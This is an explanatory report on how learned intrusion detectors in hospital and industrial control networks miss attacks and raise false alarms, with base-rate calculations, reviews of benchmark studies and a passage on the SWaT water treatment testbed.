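# Reliability of learned intrusion detectors in medical and industrial networks: missed attacks, false alarms and the risk to patients and plants

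## How a learned intrusion detector works and how its errors are counted

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a computer network, or a single computer, for signs of attack and reports them to security staff. To build a learned intrusion detector, engineers fit a statistical model to recorded traffic instead of writing the decision rule by hand. The detector labels some attacks as normal (missed detections) and some harmless traffic as an attack (false alarms). In an office, either error usually leads to a loss of money or data. In a hospital or a chemical plant, it can also delay a treatment or stop a process. The chance of that depends on the equipment, what the alarm sets off, and how rare attacks are.

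### Equipment that cannot carry its own defences

Connected medical devices include infusion pumps that deliver drugs at a programmed rate, bedside monitors that send heart rate and oxygen readings to a nurses' station, and imaging machines such as CT scanners. Similarly, in an industrial control network, sensors measure a temperature or a tank level, controllers (small, rugged computers) read the sensors and operate valves and pumps, and staff watch and intervene from operator stations. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that control physical equipment.

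Prompt software patches and a security program running in the background are the standard defences for an office computer, but much medical and industrial equipment can have neither. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, puts the typical lifetime of plant components at 10 to 15 years, against three to five for office hardware, so many components run operating systems that the vendor no longer patches. Where a patch exists, the vendor and the plant both have to test it, and the plant has to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. NIST adds that a patch can close a security hole but leave the plant worse off by removing a function the control software needs. Controllers may lack the memory to run security programs, antivirus scans can slow time-critical control, and some vendors withdraw support if the owner installs third-party software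 without approval.

Hospitals have the same problem, further complicated by the involvement of manufacturers and regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration calls a device "legacy" if it cannot reasonably be protected against current threats, according to the American Hospital Association notice *Report offers ways to address cybersecurity challenges posed by legacy medical devices* (2023). Age alone does not make a device legacy, but IMDRF (2023), the international forum of medical device regulators, notes that even a device sold with the best security of its day may no longer be adequately protected. Antivirus on a medical device usneeds the manufacturer's support or clearance, according to Compliancy Group's *Cybersecurity Practice #9*. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, wrote in 2019 that every hospital and clinic has thousands of devices that can take neither patches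 nor antivirus. JD Supra's *Mitigating Cyber Vulnerabilities in Medical Devices*, a second-hand summary of FBI advice, gives a rough figure of 53 percent for the share of connected hospital devices that had known critical vulnerabilities.

Clinical work also limits how strict the surrounding controls can be. Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven, interviewed in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026), described ward workstations that stay logged in for a whole shift and "break-glass" access, which lets a clinician open a record first and leaves the audit for later.

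That leaves the network, where a detector can work without any change to the devices it protects. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the practical reason detection appeals to plant owners. The pressure to add protection is also growing. In *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, Lee (2026) expects AI tools to keep finding flaws in equipment that nobody can patch, and recommends dividing the network into controlled zones with attack-blocking devices between them. Lee writes for Cisco, which sells such devices, but the reasoning does not depend on that.

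### From a packet to a decision

Detection begins with a sensor that copies packets, the small units in which networks carry data. The sensor usually gets them from a tap on the cable or from a switch port that mirrors traffic. NIST warns that both methods, especially mirror ports, can affect the performance of a control system.

Software then groups the packets into flows. A flow is a summary record of one network conversation, with its duration, ports and byte counts. (Some detectors score single packets, and others extract the readings and commands that packets carry, such as a tank level or a valve position.) From these records the software computes features, the model's numerical inputs. Howe, Morin and colleagues describe this step for their own detector in *A cost-sensitive approach for managing intrusion alerts in OT environments*. Their software takes addresses, port numbers and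 control flags from the packet headers, and computes packet rates and average sizes over a sliding window of, say, one second. It splits each network address into its four parts, fills in zero where a protocol lacks a field, and rescales the continuous values so that no feature dominates merely because of its units.

The model turns the features into a score for either how much the traffic resembles a known attack or how far it departs from normal. The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. An analyst then decides whether the alarm is real and responds.

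Lowering the detector's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless traffic, while raising it reduces both. No threshold eliminates both missed attacks and false alarms unless the model separates attacks from harmless traffic perfectly. NIST recommends running a new sensor in a test or learning mode first so that staff can tune it on the plant's own traffic, because behaviour that would look like an intrusion on an office network may be routine on a control network.

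### What the model has learned

Detectors differ most in what their designers fit the model to.

Designers of a classifier trained on labelled attacks start with a recording in which each item is marked as attack or harmless. They fit the model to one part, often 80 percent, and test it on the rest. Kus and colleagues found many papers reporting detection rates above 99 percent from this procedure, but they distrust these rates because the test attacks are of the same types as the training attacks. A classifier learns only patterns that its training data contains, so its detection rate can drop severely on unfamiliar attacks.

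A detector can be trained without labelled attacks. Its designers fit a model to harmless traffic only, and the detector flags whatever departs from that model. This suits industrial networks, where a controller may poll the same sensor at the same interval for years, and many medical devices, whose traffic is similarly regular. In principle, the detector can catch an attack that nobody has seen before. But it can also flag harmless traffic that is unusual, such as traffic from a technician's laptop, a replacement pump or a rare but legitimate emergency procedure. Kus and colleagues note that detectors trained only on harmless data generally have lower detection performance and more false alarms. A long-standing concern about detectors that keep updating themselves is that an intruder can gradually shift the baseline until the intrusion counts as normal.

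A model of the physical process uses sensor readings rather than network traffic. It predicts the next value from earlier values and commands, and the detector raises an alarm when the difference between prediction and reading gets too large. If a tank's inlet is open and its outlet pump is off, for example, the level has to rise at a rate determined by the inflow and the tank's width, so a flat reading means that something is wrong. This is the natural defence against attacks that use ordinary messages. Kus and colleagues give the examples of legitimate-looking packets timed to push a process into an unsafe state and small manipulations of the acidity in a water treatment plant. But a physical model cannot easily tell a falsified sensor from a broken one, and it does not detect an intruder who has entered the network but not yet touched the process.

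Real products mix these approaches, and it can be hard to tell which one a given neural network is using. A classifier trained on both attacks and normal traffic may have learned what normal traffic looks like, or it may have memorised the attacks.

### Watching or blocking

A passive detector works on a copy of the traffic, and its only output is an alarm. InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* explains that the traffic itself never passes through the detector, so the detector adds no delay.

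Every message has to pass through an inline device, so the device can stop an attack in progress. According to the 2012 draft revision of NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, such a prevention system can end a connection, block a user or address, block all access to the threatened machine, strip the malicious part from a message, or reconfigure a firewall to do the blocking. A sensor that works from a copy of the traffic but can command a firewall or a switch can do the same kind of harm as an inline blocker, since its mistakes can interrupt traffic. Administrators can usually switch the blocking functions off and run the same product as a pure detector, so whether a device is passive or inline often depends on its settings. NIST never finished the draft, and the 2007 edition of the guide has not been replaced.

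When an inline device fails, it can either let all traffic through unchecked or stop all of it. Both are a problem for a plant that must keep running or an infusion pump waiting for an order, and NIST asks owners to decide before installation which the device should do.

### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Each item a detector classifies has one of four outcomes. An attack either raises an alarm (a true positive, TP) or does not (a false negative, FN, or missed detection). A harmless item either raises an alarm (a false positive, FP, or false alarm) or does not (a true negative, TN). The usual measures are ratios of the counts of these outcomes.

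- Detection rate, or recall: TP / (TP + FN), the share of all attacks that the detector flags.
- False alarm rate: FP / (FP + TN), the share of all harmless items that the detector flags.
- Precision: TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real attacks.
- F1: 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall), a single score that is high only when precision and recall both are.

The detection rate and the false alarm rate are properties of the detector on a given kind of traffic. Precision is different, because it also depends on how common attacks are, and it is precision that the analyst experiences. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of all monitored traffic that is malicious. Let *d* be the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Out of *N* items, *N·p* are malicious and the detector flags *N·p·d* of them. The other *N·(1 − p)* are harmless and it flags *N·(1 − p)·f* of those. So

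precision = *p·d* / (*p·d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

and *N* cancels. A second form makes the problem easier to see. The odds that an alarm is real equal the odds that any item is malicious, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by *d*/*f*. If attacks are one item in 100,000, the detector has to flag attacks about 100,000 times more readily than harmless items before an alarm is even a coin toss.

A hypothetical but plausible hospital network carries 5,000,000 harmless flows and 50 malicious ones a day. A detector with a detection rate of 99 percent and a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would flag, on average, 49.5 of the malicious flows and 5,000 of the harmless ones each day. Its precision would be only 49.5 / 5,049.5, or about 1 percent. An analyst who spent one minute on each alarm would need about 84 hours to review one day's alarms.

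Changing the false alarm rate and leaving everything else alone gives this:

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 49.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 49.5 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 500 | 49.5 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 50 | 49.5 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 5 | 49.5 | 91% |

The false alarm rate must fall to about 0.001 percent, or one harmless flow in 100,000, before half the alarms are real. Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because a detector that caught all 50 malicious flows at the original false alarm rate would still have a precision of 1 percent.

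The same hospital example shows how published scores can mislead. The detector's accuracy, the share of all flows that it labels correctly, is 99.9 percent, but a device that never raised an alarm would score 99.999 percent. Researchers who tested the same detector on a data set that was half attacks would correctly measure a precision of 99.9 percent, but that figure would not apply to the hospital, where the base rate is one in 100,000. F1 also depends on the base rate. It is about 0.99 on the balanced test set and about 0.02 in the hospital.

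### Where the argument comes from, and its limits

Axelsson (1999) introduced the base-rate argument to this field in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and published a fuller journal version a year later as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson took the argument from medical testing. If a test is 99 percent accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

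Axelsson imagined a small computer site that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. The base rate is then 20 in a million. With a perfect detection rate and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66 percent of alarms are real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70 percent, the figure is 58 percent. If the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent of alarms are real, even if the detector never misses an attack. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits what an intrusion detector can achieve, and that the limit would tighten because faster computers produce more records while intrusions probably do not increase as quickly.

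Axelsson also acknowledged that the weakest part of the argument was how many false alarms a person will tolerate, which nobody had tested for computer security. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and steel mills suggested that most people have stopped believing a device by the time half of its alarms are false. This is evidence by analogy, though the analogy is close for a plant control room.

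A weakness of the calculation is that it counts individual flows. The hospital's 50 malicious flows may all belong to one intruder, and an alarm on any one of them could be enough. In that case the owner could raise the threshold, accept a much lower detection rate per flow, and still catch the intruder. If each flow had an independent 10 percent chance of detection, the chance of missing all 50 would be about half a percent. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a detector that misjudges one flow of an attack will tend to misjudge similar ones. Grouping related flows helps, but per-flow scores can't predict by how much.

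Low precision can also be acceptable. Howe and colleagues compare an attack that costs a company $10,000 with a false alarm that costs $20 of an analyst's time. At those prices, a company that catches one attack and handles 200 false alarms still comes out $6,000 ahead. They choose the threshold that minimises expected cost, *p·β·b* + (1 − *p*)·*α·a*, where *p* is the base rate, *β* the share of attacks missed, *b* the cost of a miss, *α* the false alarm rate and *a* the cost of a false alarm. With the hospital's base rate and the same prices, letting the false alarm rate rise by 0.001 percentage points pays only if the miss rate falls by at least 0.2 points. The method is sound when each error can be given a price, as with a stolen file. The cost of a pump stopping during surgery depends on the patient and the moment, so a fixed *a* can't represent every false alarm.

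### From an error to an injury

A missed attack causes harm only if it reaches something critical and every other barrier fails. Many plants have a strong barrier in the safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed limit. Traditionally, this system is not connected to the control network, so an intruder there cannot disable it. NIST notes that some newer designs connect the two, which makes the safety system less independent of an attack on the control network. On a hospital ward, the remaining barrier may be a nurse who notices that a patient looks unwell.

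The time to harm runs from the start of an attack to the injury, damage or loss of service that follows if nobody intervenes. The detection delay runs from the start of the attack to the alarm. An alarm is useful when the detection delay plus the time to respond is shorter than the time to harm. An alarm that comes too late to protect the patient or the plant still raises the detection rate, and none of the four measures above separates late alarms from timely ones. The response can be slow because many industrial sites are remote and unstaffed. NIST gives the example of a temperature alarm that has to go off earlier than it otherwise would because somebody must travel to the site.

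False alarms can cause harm by making staff less attentive. Staff who have cleared a hundred false alarms will treat the next one with less care, and if it is real, they can miss an attack that the detector caught. The problem is older than computer networks. Axelsson cites a 1948 source advising intruders to tackle an electronic alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

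False alarms can also cause harm without an attacker, by triggering an automatic response. NIST acknowledges that containing an incident may mean disconnecting communications or shutting a process down, and a false alarm can trigger the same measures. If the hospital's detector were inline and blocked whatever it flagged, it would cut 5,000 harmless conversations a day. Most of these, such as checks for software updates, could fail without hurting anyone, but blocking a drug order on its way to a pump might harm a patient. A detector built on a model of normal traffic flags what is unusual, and an emergency on a ward or in a control room is likely to produce unusual traffic, so false alarms are more likely when messages have to get through.

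## Detectors tested on a network they were not trained on

The hospital calculation used assumed rates of detection and false alarms. Researchers usually measure these rates on a benchmark, a public recording of network traffic in which every item is labelled harmless or attack. Hospitals and plants rarely publish recordings of real intrusions, so benchmark makers build a small test network, attack it themselves and record the traffic. Detectors are usually trained on some of these records and tested on the rest, so their scores reflect one network and one set of attacks. A hospital that installs the detector has a different network and may face different attacks.

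### High scores on medical benchmarks

Research on medical networks often uses two benchmarks. Researchers at the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity made CICIoMT2024 by launching 18 kinds of attack against a test network of 40 medical devices, 25 real and 15 simulated. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis made WUSTL-EHMS-2020 by connecting patient sensors to a monitoring system, then spoofing and altering the readings in transit. Its records combine traffic measurements with vital signs.

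Khatun (2026) tested a small neural network that looks for patterns across neighbouring input values in *Deep Learning for Cyber Threat Detection and Mitigation in Healthcare-IoT*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Limerick. On part of CICIoMT2024, Khatun reports 99.90 percent accuracy in separating harmless traffic from one kind of flood, an attack that sends so many messages that the target cannot work normally. Accuracy was 98.82 percent on a harder version with harmless traffic, two kinds of flood, and ARP spoofing, in which an attacker impersonates another device on the local network.

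The results for each class are less impressive. About 91 percent of the test records were floods, and the model caught all of them. But it also labelled 20 percent of the harmless records as attacks, and only 16 percent of the records it labelled as spoofing were spoofing. (These figures imply an overall accuracy closer to 98.1 percent than 98.82.) In the hospital example, a false alarm rate of 0.001 percent meant that half the alarms were real. This model's false alarm rate was 20,000 times higher, even on the network it was trained on.

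Khatun cites a detector by Kumari and colleagues with an accuracy of 91.61 percent on WUSTL-EHMS-2020. Attacks make up 12.5 percent of that benchmark, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 87.5 percent of the time. To avoid this problem, Kumari and colleagues tested on a balanced set of 8,159 harmless and 8,159 attack records, but they did not explain how they balanced it. The whole benchmark has about 16,300 records, roughly 2,000 of them attacks, so most of the 8,159 attack records must be copies or synthetic variants. If the team added them before splitting the data, the test set would contain near-copies of training records.

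### A model that flagged every flow

Khatun also tested a model on a data set from other devices. The model was trained on harmless traffic and 14 kinds of attack from CICIoT2023, a recording of 105 general smart devices such as indoor cameras. Khatun then tested it, without retraining, on 146,436 flows from IoMT-TrafficData, a recording of healthcare devices. IoMT-TrafficData labels a flow only as harmless or attack, so Khatun merged the 14 attack classes into one. A flow counted as harmless only if the model gave the harmless class a probability of at least 0.7.

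The model had an accuracy of 51.78 percent, a precision of 51.78 percent and a recall of 100 percent, which means that it flagged every flow, with about thirty possible exceptions because of rounding. At 100 percent recall, FN is 0, so accuracy is (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN), while precision is TP / (TP + FP). Since there were false alarms, the two are equal only if TN is 0. The 51.78 percent is therefore the share of attacks in the test data, and a device that always raised an alarm would have got the same score.

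Khatun also reports an F1 of 65.58 percent, but the reported precision of 51.78 percent and recall of 100 percent give 68.2 percent.

Khatun attributes the false alarms to the difference between general and medical traffic "rather than a model limitation" and expects that adapting the model to medical data would help. That is plausible, because the same kind of network reached 96.72 percent when Khatun trained it on IoMT-TrafficData. But the design of the test also made alarms more likely. Khatun had added synthetic records to the smaller classes until all 15 were the same size, so only one training record in 15 was harmless. If an unfamiliar flow doesn't clearly match one of the 15 classes, the model will seldom give any class a probability of 0.7, and the rule turned every such case into an alarm. The two data sets also use different measurements to describe traffic. Khatun reshaped the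 32 columns of the medical data to fit the model's input, so the model may have received a byte ratio in a position that held a packet rate during training.

A detector that flags every conversation on a hospital network is useless as a passive monitor, and it is dangerous if it also blocks the traffic it flags.

### Four small models on two other industrial networks

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) ran a more careful test on industrial data in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*. They built four models, each under 8 kilobytes and small enough for the modest computers at the edge of a plant network. One was a decision tree, which classifies a record through a series of yes-or-no questions. The other three were neural networks: a simple feed-forward network, a convolutional network and an LSTM, which is designed for sequences.

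They trained all four on Edge-IIoTset, a testbed recording with 14 kinds of attack, and tested them without retraining on two other recordings. Gotham 2025 contains packets from 104 devices, and WUSTL-IIoT-2021 contains flows from an industrial control testbed. No raw measurement appears in all three data sets, so Hakim and colleagues reduced every record to 16 yes-or-no features that they could compute for each. These give the protocol, four control flags used by the TCP protocol, and a rough category for the source and destination ports. (A port is a number that identifies the program at one end of a conversation.)

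On held-out records from Edge-IIoTset, all four models had an F1 of about 0.97. On the other networks, with attacks at their natural share of each recording, F1 fell to between 0.18 and 0.28 for Gotham (10.6 percent attacks) and between 0.09 and 0.13 for WUSTL (7.3 percent). The table gives the detection rates and F1 scores that Hakim and colleagues report, and false alarm rates calculated from their accuracy figures. The last row is for a device that flags everything.

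| Model | Gotham: attacks flagged | Gotham: harmless flagged | Gotham: F1 | WUSTL: attacks flagged | WUSTL: harmless flagged | WUSTL: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 57% | 56% | 0.18 | 98% | 99% | 0.13 |
| Feed-forward network | 58% | 36% | 0.25 | 74% | 99% | 0.10 |
| Convolutional network | 46% | 39% | 0.19 | 73% | 98% | 0.10 |
| LSTM | 61% | 34% | 0.28 | 67% | 99% | 0.09 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 0.19 | 100% | 100% | 0.14 |

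The false alarm rates can be calculated from recall and accuracy. For the decision tree on WUSTL, the test sample had 299,832 flows, about 21,900 of them attacks and 277,900 harmless. The tree's recall was 0.976, so it flagged about 21,400 of the attacks. Its accuracy was 0.078, so it labelled about 23,400 flows correctly, of which only about 2,000 were harmless. The tree raised false alarms on the other 275,900 harmless flows, or 99 percent of the harmless traffic.

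On WUSTL, no model scored better than flagging everything would have. The three neural networks flagged a smaller share of the attacks than of the harmless traffic, so an alarm from one of them was weak evidence that the flow was harmless. The LSTM and the feed-forward network did a little better on Gotham, where they flagged a larger share of the attacks than of the harmless traffic, but they still flagged about a third of the harmless packets. Even on Edge-IIoTset, the false alarm rate works out to about 0.7 percent, which is far too high for a network where attacks are rare.

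Hakim and colleagues repeated the test on samples they describe as balanced, although the reported scores imply that attacks made up about 10 percent of the Gotham sample and 37 percent of the WUSTL sample. On these samples every model scored higher on WUSTL than on Gotham, the reverse of the result with natural attack shares. They conclude that the choice of test sample can change which network looks harder. The reversal is mostly due to the effect of the attack share on F1. When the share falls from 37 to 7 percent, the F1 of a detector that flags everything falls from 0.54 to 0.14, close to the tree's drop from 0.53 to 0.13.

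### Shortcuts in the training data

A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that separates attacks from harmless traffic only because of how someone made the recording. According to Hakim and colleagues, Engelen and colleagues found that a classifier could get high accuracy on a widely used office benchmark using only the destination port.

To prevent this, Hakim and colleagues replaced each port number with one of four categories: no port, below 1024, 1024 to 49151, and 49152 or above. This removed part of the problem. The tree and the LSTM had done much better than the other two models on Edge-IIoTset with exact port numbers, but all four scored the same with the categories. However, the models still relied on the categories. Hakim and colleagues applied SHAP, which divides a model's prediction among its input features, to the tree and the feed-forward network. The five most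 influential features in both models were all port categories, with 83 percent of the total influence in the tree and 73 percent in the network.

The tree's most influential feature was a missing destination port. This occurs in 40.5 percent of the attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset, the training data, but in only 0.42 percent in Gotham and 0.09 percent in WUSTL, the two target networks.

The recording software probably failed to capture some of those missing ports. ICMP messages, such as pings, have no ports, but they make up only 11.5 percent of the training traffic. About half the training records are attacks, so ICMP can account for at most 23 of the 40.5 percentage points. Nearly all the other traffic is TCP, which always uses ports, so the remaining records probably should have had them.

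The shortcut does not fully explain the failure. The tree flagged nearly everything in WUSTL, even though its main sign of an attack is almost absent there, which should have made it miss attacks. Something else must have made harmless WUSTL traffic look like an attack. The cause may be the four TCP flag features, which Hakim and colleagues filled with zeros because the WUSTL recording has no TCP flags. They did not measure the effect of doing so, and they did not retrain the models without any port information. Removing the best-known shortcut is not enough to make a model transfer reliably. In a 2026 study that Hakim and colleagues discuss, Bilal and colleagues left out ports and network addresses and still lost up to 30 percentage points of F1 when they moved a model between industrial data sets.

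Shortcuts can be more dangerous in medical data, because the feature a detector relies on may be a symptom. Khatun made a data set by simulating 24 wearable sensors, 14 normal and ten attacking, that report temperature, heart rate and oxygen level. The normal sensors sent one message a minute, and the flooding sensors sent one every 20 seconds. Khatun's neural network classified 99.32 percent of the test records correctly, but a decision tree with at most three checks in a row classified every record correctly. A tree limited to two checks still reached about 97 percent. It first compared the number of messages a sensor had sent with the average. It then classified the sensor as normal if its highest temperature reading was below 103, presumably in degrees Fahrenheit (39.4 °C), and as tampering otherwise. On a real ward, that rule would raise an alarm for a patient with a high fever.

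### Retraining on local traffic

If a model fails because the new network is different, the obvious remedy is to retrain it on some of that network's traffic. Hakim and colleagues tried this with Gotham. They set aside half of the sample for testing and retrained the models on up to a quarter of the other half, 14,805 labelled records.

The decision tree's F1 stayed at about 0.17 until it had all 14,805 new records, when it rose to 0.64. The LSTM reached 0.59 with only 2,961 records, then fell back to 0.43 with 14,805. The feed-forward network went from 0.26 to 0.29, and the convolutional network did not improve. The tree had an advantage because Hakim and colleagues rebuilt it from the original training data plus the new records, while they updated the neural networks on the new records alone. They updated the LSTM and the convolutional network in the same way, so the difference between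 them is better evidence that recovery depends on the type of model. Nobody has run the same test on WUSTL, where the false alarms were worst.

Even the best result was well short of 0.97, and the retraining needed labelled attacks from the local network. About a tenth of the Gotham sample is attacks, so 14,805 records would include roughly 1,500 attack records. A hospital that has never found an intruder has no such records, so its staff would have to attack their own network, or a copy of it, to create them.

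### Copies of the same record in training and test data

A test on the training network can be misleading if the same records appear in both the training and test data. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, audited CICIoT2023, the benchmark on which Khatun trained the model that flagged everything. It has 46.8 million records with 39 features each. Tolay removed 1,040 records with missing or infinite values and compared the rest using hashes, which are short fingerprints of each record. Of these, 21.1 million were distinct and 25.6 million, or 54.8 percent, were exact repeats of another record.

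The repeats are not necessarily errors. A flood consists of many nearly identical messages, and their summary records can easily match in all 39 features. But if a researcher splits the records at random, copies of the same record can end up in both the training and test sets. Tolay found 1.9 million groups of identical records. Adding one original per group to the 25.6 million repeats gives 27.5 million records with at least one copy, or 59 percent of the data. If 80 percent of the records go into the training set, a test record with a single copy has an 80 percent chance that its copy is in the training set, and a record with more copies has a higher chance. So between 47 and 59 percent of the test records would be identical to training records. The model can classify those correctly by memorizing them, so the score is a poor measure of how it would perform on traffic it has not seen.

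Tolay kept one copy of each record and used its hash to assign it to the training, validation or test set. Tolay also removed identical records that had different labels in the original data, since no model that sees only those features could tell them apart. The method does not catch records that are almost identical, or records from the same burst of traffic that differ in one feature, so Tolay claims only that no exact copies cross the split.

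CICIoT2023 also inflates scores because only 2.3 percent of its records are harmless. A detector that flagged every record would be 97.7 percent accurate.

### Attacks left out of training

A detector can also face a new type of attack on the network it was trained on. In the best-known experiment on this, from 2022, Kus and colleagues tested three published classifiers on a recording from a gas pipeline testbed with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. About 22 percent of the recording's 274,628 packets belong to attacks, which are of 35 types in seven categories. The classifiers were a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees), a support vector machine (which draws a boundary between the classes) and a neural network for sequences.

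The researchers removed one type of attack from the training data, trained the classifier on the rest, and measured how many packets of the missing type it detected. They repeated this for every type and every category of attack, each time over five different splits of the data. For some kinds of attack, the detection rate fell to between 3.2 and 14.7 percent. The random forest did worse on packets that tampered with control parameters, detecting 97.8 percent of them when such attacks were in its training data and 2.2 percent when they were not. For commands that changed the state of the equipment, the neural network's detection rate fell from 90.3 to 6.3 percent. Both kinds of attack are among the most dangerous because they act on the pump and the valve.

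The random forest and the neural network still detected almost all of the unseen attacks that injected unusual function codes, the numbers that specify what kind of operation a controller should perform. All three classifiers also detected a scan that used device addresses that never occur in normal operation. Attacks that reported impossible pressures, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, were easy to detect without training on them. A similar attack that reported plausible pressures, such as 7.52, was much harder to detect.

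To find out why the classifiers detected some unseen attacks, Kus and colleagues reversed the experiment and trained each classifier on a single category of attack. A model trained only on function code attacks also detected many scans, and vice versa, because both use codes that normal traffic does not. Training on one kind of false sensor reading helped classifiers detect the other kind. These overlaps largely match the unseen attacks that the classifiers detected in the first experiment. Kus and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had mostly learned the signatures of particular attacks, and that they detected unseen attacks because these resembled known ones.

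The experiment covers one small testbed and three classifiers, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Faulty copies of the classifiers are unlikely to explain the results, because Wolsing (2026) re-ran the same three in the usual way and got accuracies within two percentage points of the published ones (*On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, doctoral dissertation, RWTH Aachen University).

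An intruder can also disguise a known attack. Hakim and colleagues used software that repeatedly changes a record's features until the model misclassifies it. On 100 records from the training network, the accuracy of the decision tree and the convolutional network fell by about 45 percentage points. The accuracy of the other two models, which had done best on Gotham, fell by 88 points, to 6 percent. The sample is small, and the software could change the features freely, so some altered records may not correspond to any packet an attacker could send.

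### Moving the method instead of the model

A plant can train a detector on its own harmless data, so it doesn't need labelled attacks. Different plants can then use the same method, but each trains its own model. Wolsing tested how well this works by converting data from different plants and protocols to a common format, so that the same detectors could run on all of them.

Two of the detectors watch network traffic. One learns the usual time between messages of the same type, and the other learns the usual order of messages. Wolsing ran both on attacks against a power grid and against a system that uses the Modbus protocol. The timing detector recognised a flood and a man-in-the-middle attack (an intruder intercepts messages and changes them) almost perfectly, but the version based on average times missed all of the more advanced manipulations of grid messages. The order detector caught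 nearly all of those manipulations but missed the man-in-the-middle attack entirely, which left the order of messages unchanged. The original tests of both detectors used artificial attacks inserted into recorded traffic, and the results were a poor guide to which real attack sequences the detectors would catch.

Wolsing also tested detectors that watch the physical process, on data from SWaT (a water treatment testbed), WADI (a water distribution testbed), HAI (a simulation of power generation with real hardware) and BATADAL (a model of a city's water network). Seq2Seq-NN predicts the next sensor values with a neural network. TABOR learns how long a sensor trend should last and which pump and valve settings go with it. PASAD looks for a change in the structure of a single signal, and Invariant learns rules such as "if the tank is filling, the inlet is open". The table shows the share of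 attacks each detector caught, followed by its number of separate false alarms. Wolsing counted an alarm as false only if it was more than 60 seconds from any attack.

| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq-NN | 75%, 36 | 64%, 7 | 26%, 14 | 14%, 1 |
| TABOR | 56%, 27 | 57%, 3 | 46%, 4 | 14%, 2 |
| PASAD | 44%, 14 | 36%, 3 | 16%, 51 | 79%, 32 |
| Invariant | 86%, 185 | 43%, 2 | 50%, 14 | 100%, 865 |
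| MinMax | 67%, 7 | 57%, 3 | 86%, 3 | 43%, 0 |
| GeCo | 86%, 4 | 79%, 0 | 90%, 8 | 100%, 0 |

The first four detectors had all originally been tested on SWaT data, and only Invariant had also been tested on WADI. Performance on the other plants varied widely. Invariant detected every attack in BATADAL, but only because it raised an alarm almost constantly. TABOR raised only four false alarms on HAI, but they covered large parts of the recording, and only about 5 percent of the time points it flagged belonged to an attack. Wolsing suspects that BATADAL is difficult because it has one reading an hour, while the others have one a second. More careful tuning might also have improved some of the results.

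Training on local harmless data therefore solves the labelling problem, but the method may still not suit the plant. To find out, an operator needs some test attacks, though far fewer than a classifier would need for training.

### Recent claims of success on unseen attacks

GeCo (Wolsing et al., 2025) has the best results in the table, detecting 101 of the 114 attacks in the four data sets with 12 false alarms. It trains only on harmless data, so every attack in the test was new to it, and this design supports the claim that it can detect unseen attacks. MinMax, from an earlier paper by the same group, passes the same test with a much simpler rule. It stores the lowest and highest value of each sensor during training, doubles that range, and raises an alarm when a reading falls outside it.

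Wolsing notes that the group designed GeCo and MinMax with the same four data sets it used to evaluate them, so the designers could have made choices that happen to suit those plants. A plant they had never examined would be a stronger test. Like any detector that models the physical process, both also miss intruders who have not yet affected that process.

Khatun's claims of generalisation have weaker support. One chapter reports what it calls a cross-dataset evaluation of a small model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. But for the industrial data set CICIIoT2025, Khatun trained the model on 70 percent of the records and tested it on the remaining 30 percent, so the training and test traffic came from the same recording. The model detected 89 percent of attacks, which Khatun considers consistent with the aim of detecting attacks, but even on this familiar traffic it also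 flagged 20,336 of the 32,878 harmless test records, or 62 percent.

Khatun's 99.32 percent result on simulated wearable sensors came from a test in which all three kinds of attack were also in the training data. The test records came from later in the same simulation, with the same sensors and sending intervals. Khatun also suggests that this result shows a capacity to generalise across attack patterns, but the experiment included no unseen kind of attack and no second network. In the only test where Khatun moved a trained model to other devices, the model flagged every flow.

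## A water treatment process: how much harm an undetected attack can do

The number of attacks a detector catches does not measure the harm that the missed ones can do. A missed attack on a water tank may raise the level by a few millimetres or flood the room, depending partly on how the detector's alarm works. Researchers have studied this on SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), the testbed that produced one of the four data sets Wolsing used to compare process detectors.

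### The plant and its recorded attacks

SWaT is a room-sized working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It treats about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, each with its own controller. The first stores raw water in a tank. The next four dose the water with chemicals, filter it, remove leftover chlorine and push it through fine membranes. The last stores the treated water.

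Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment Systems*, describe how they ran the plant day and night for 11 days and logged 51 sensors, pumps and valves once a second. They left the plant alone for seven days and attacked it during the last four. To do so, they intercepted messages between the controllers and the supervisory computer and replaced the values inside. They list 36 attacks, 26 of them on a single point in a single stage. (The testbed's operator counts 41 attacks in the same recording, on iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page.)

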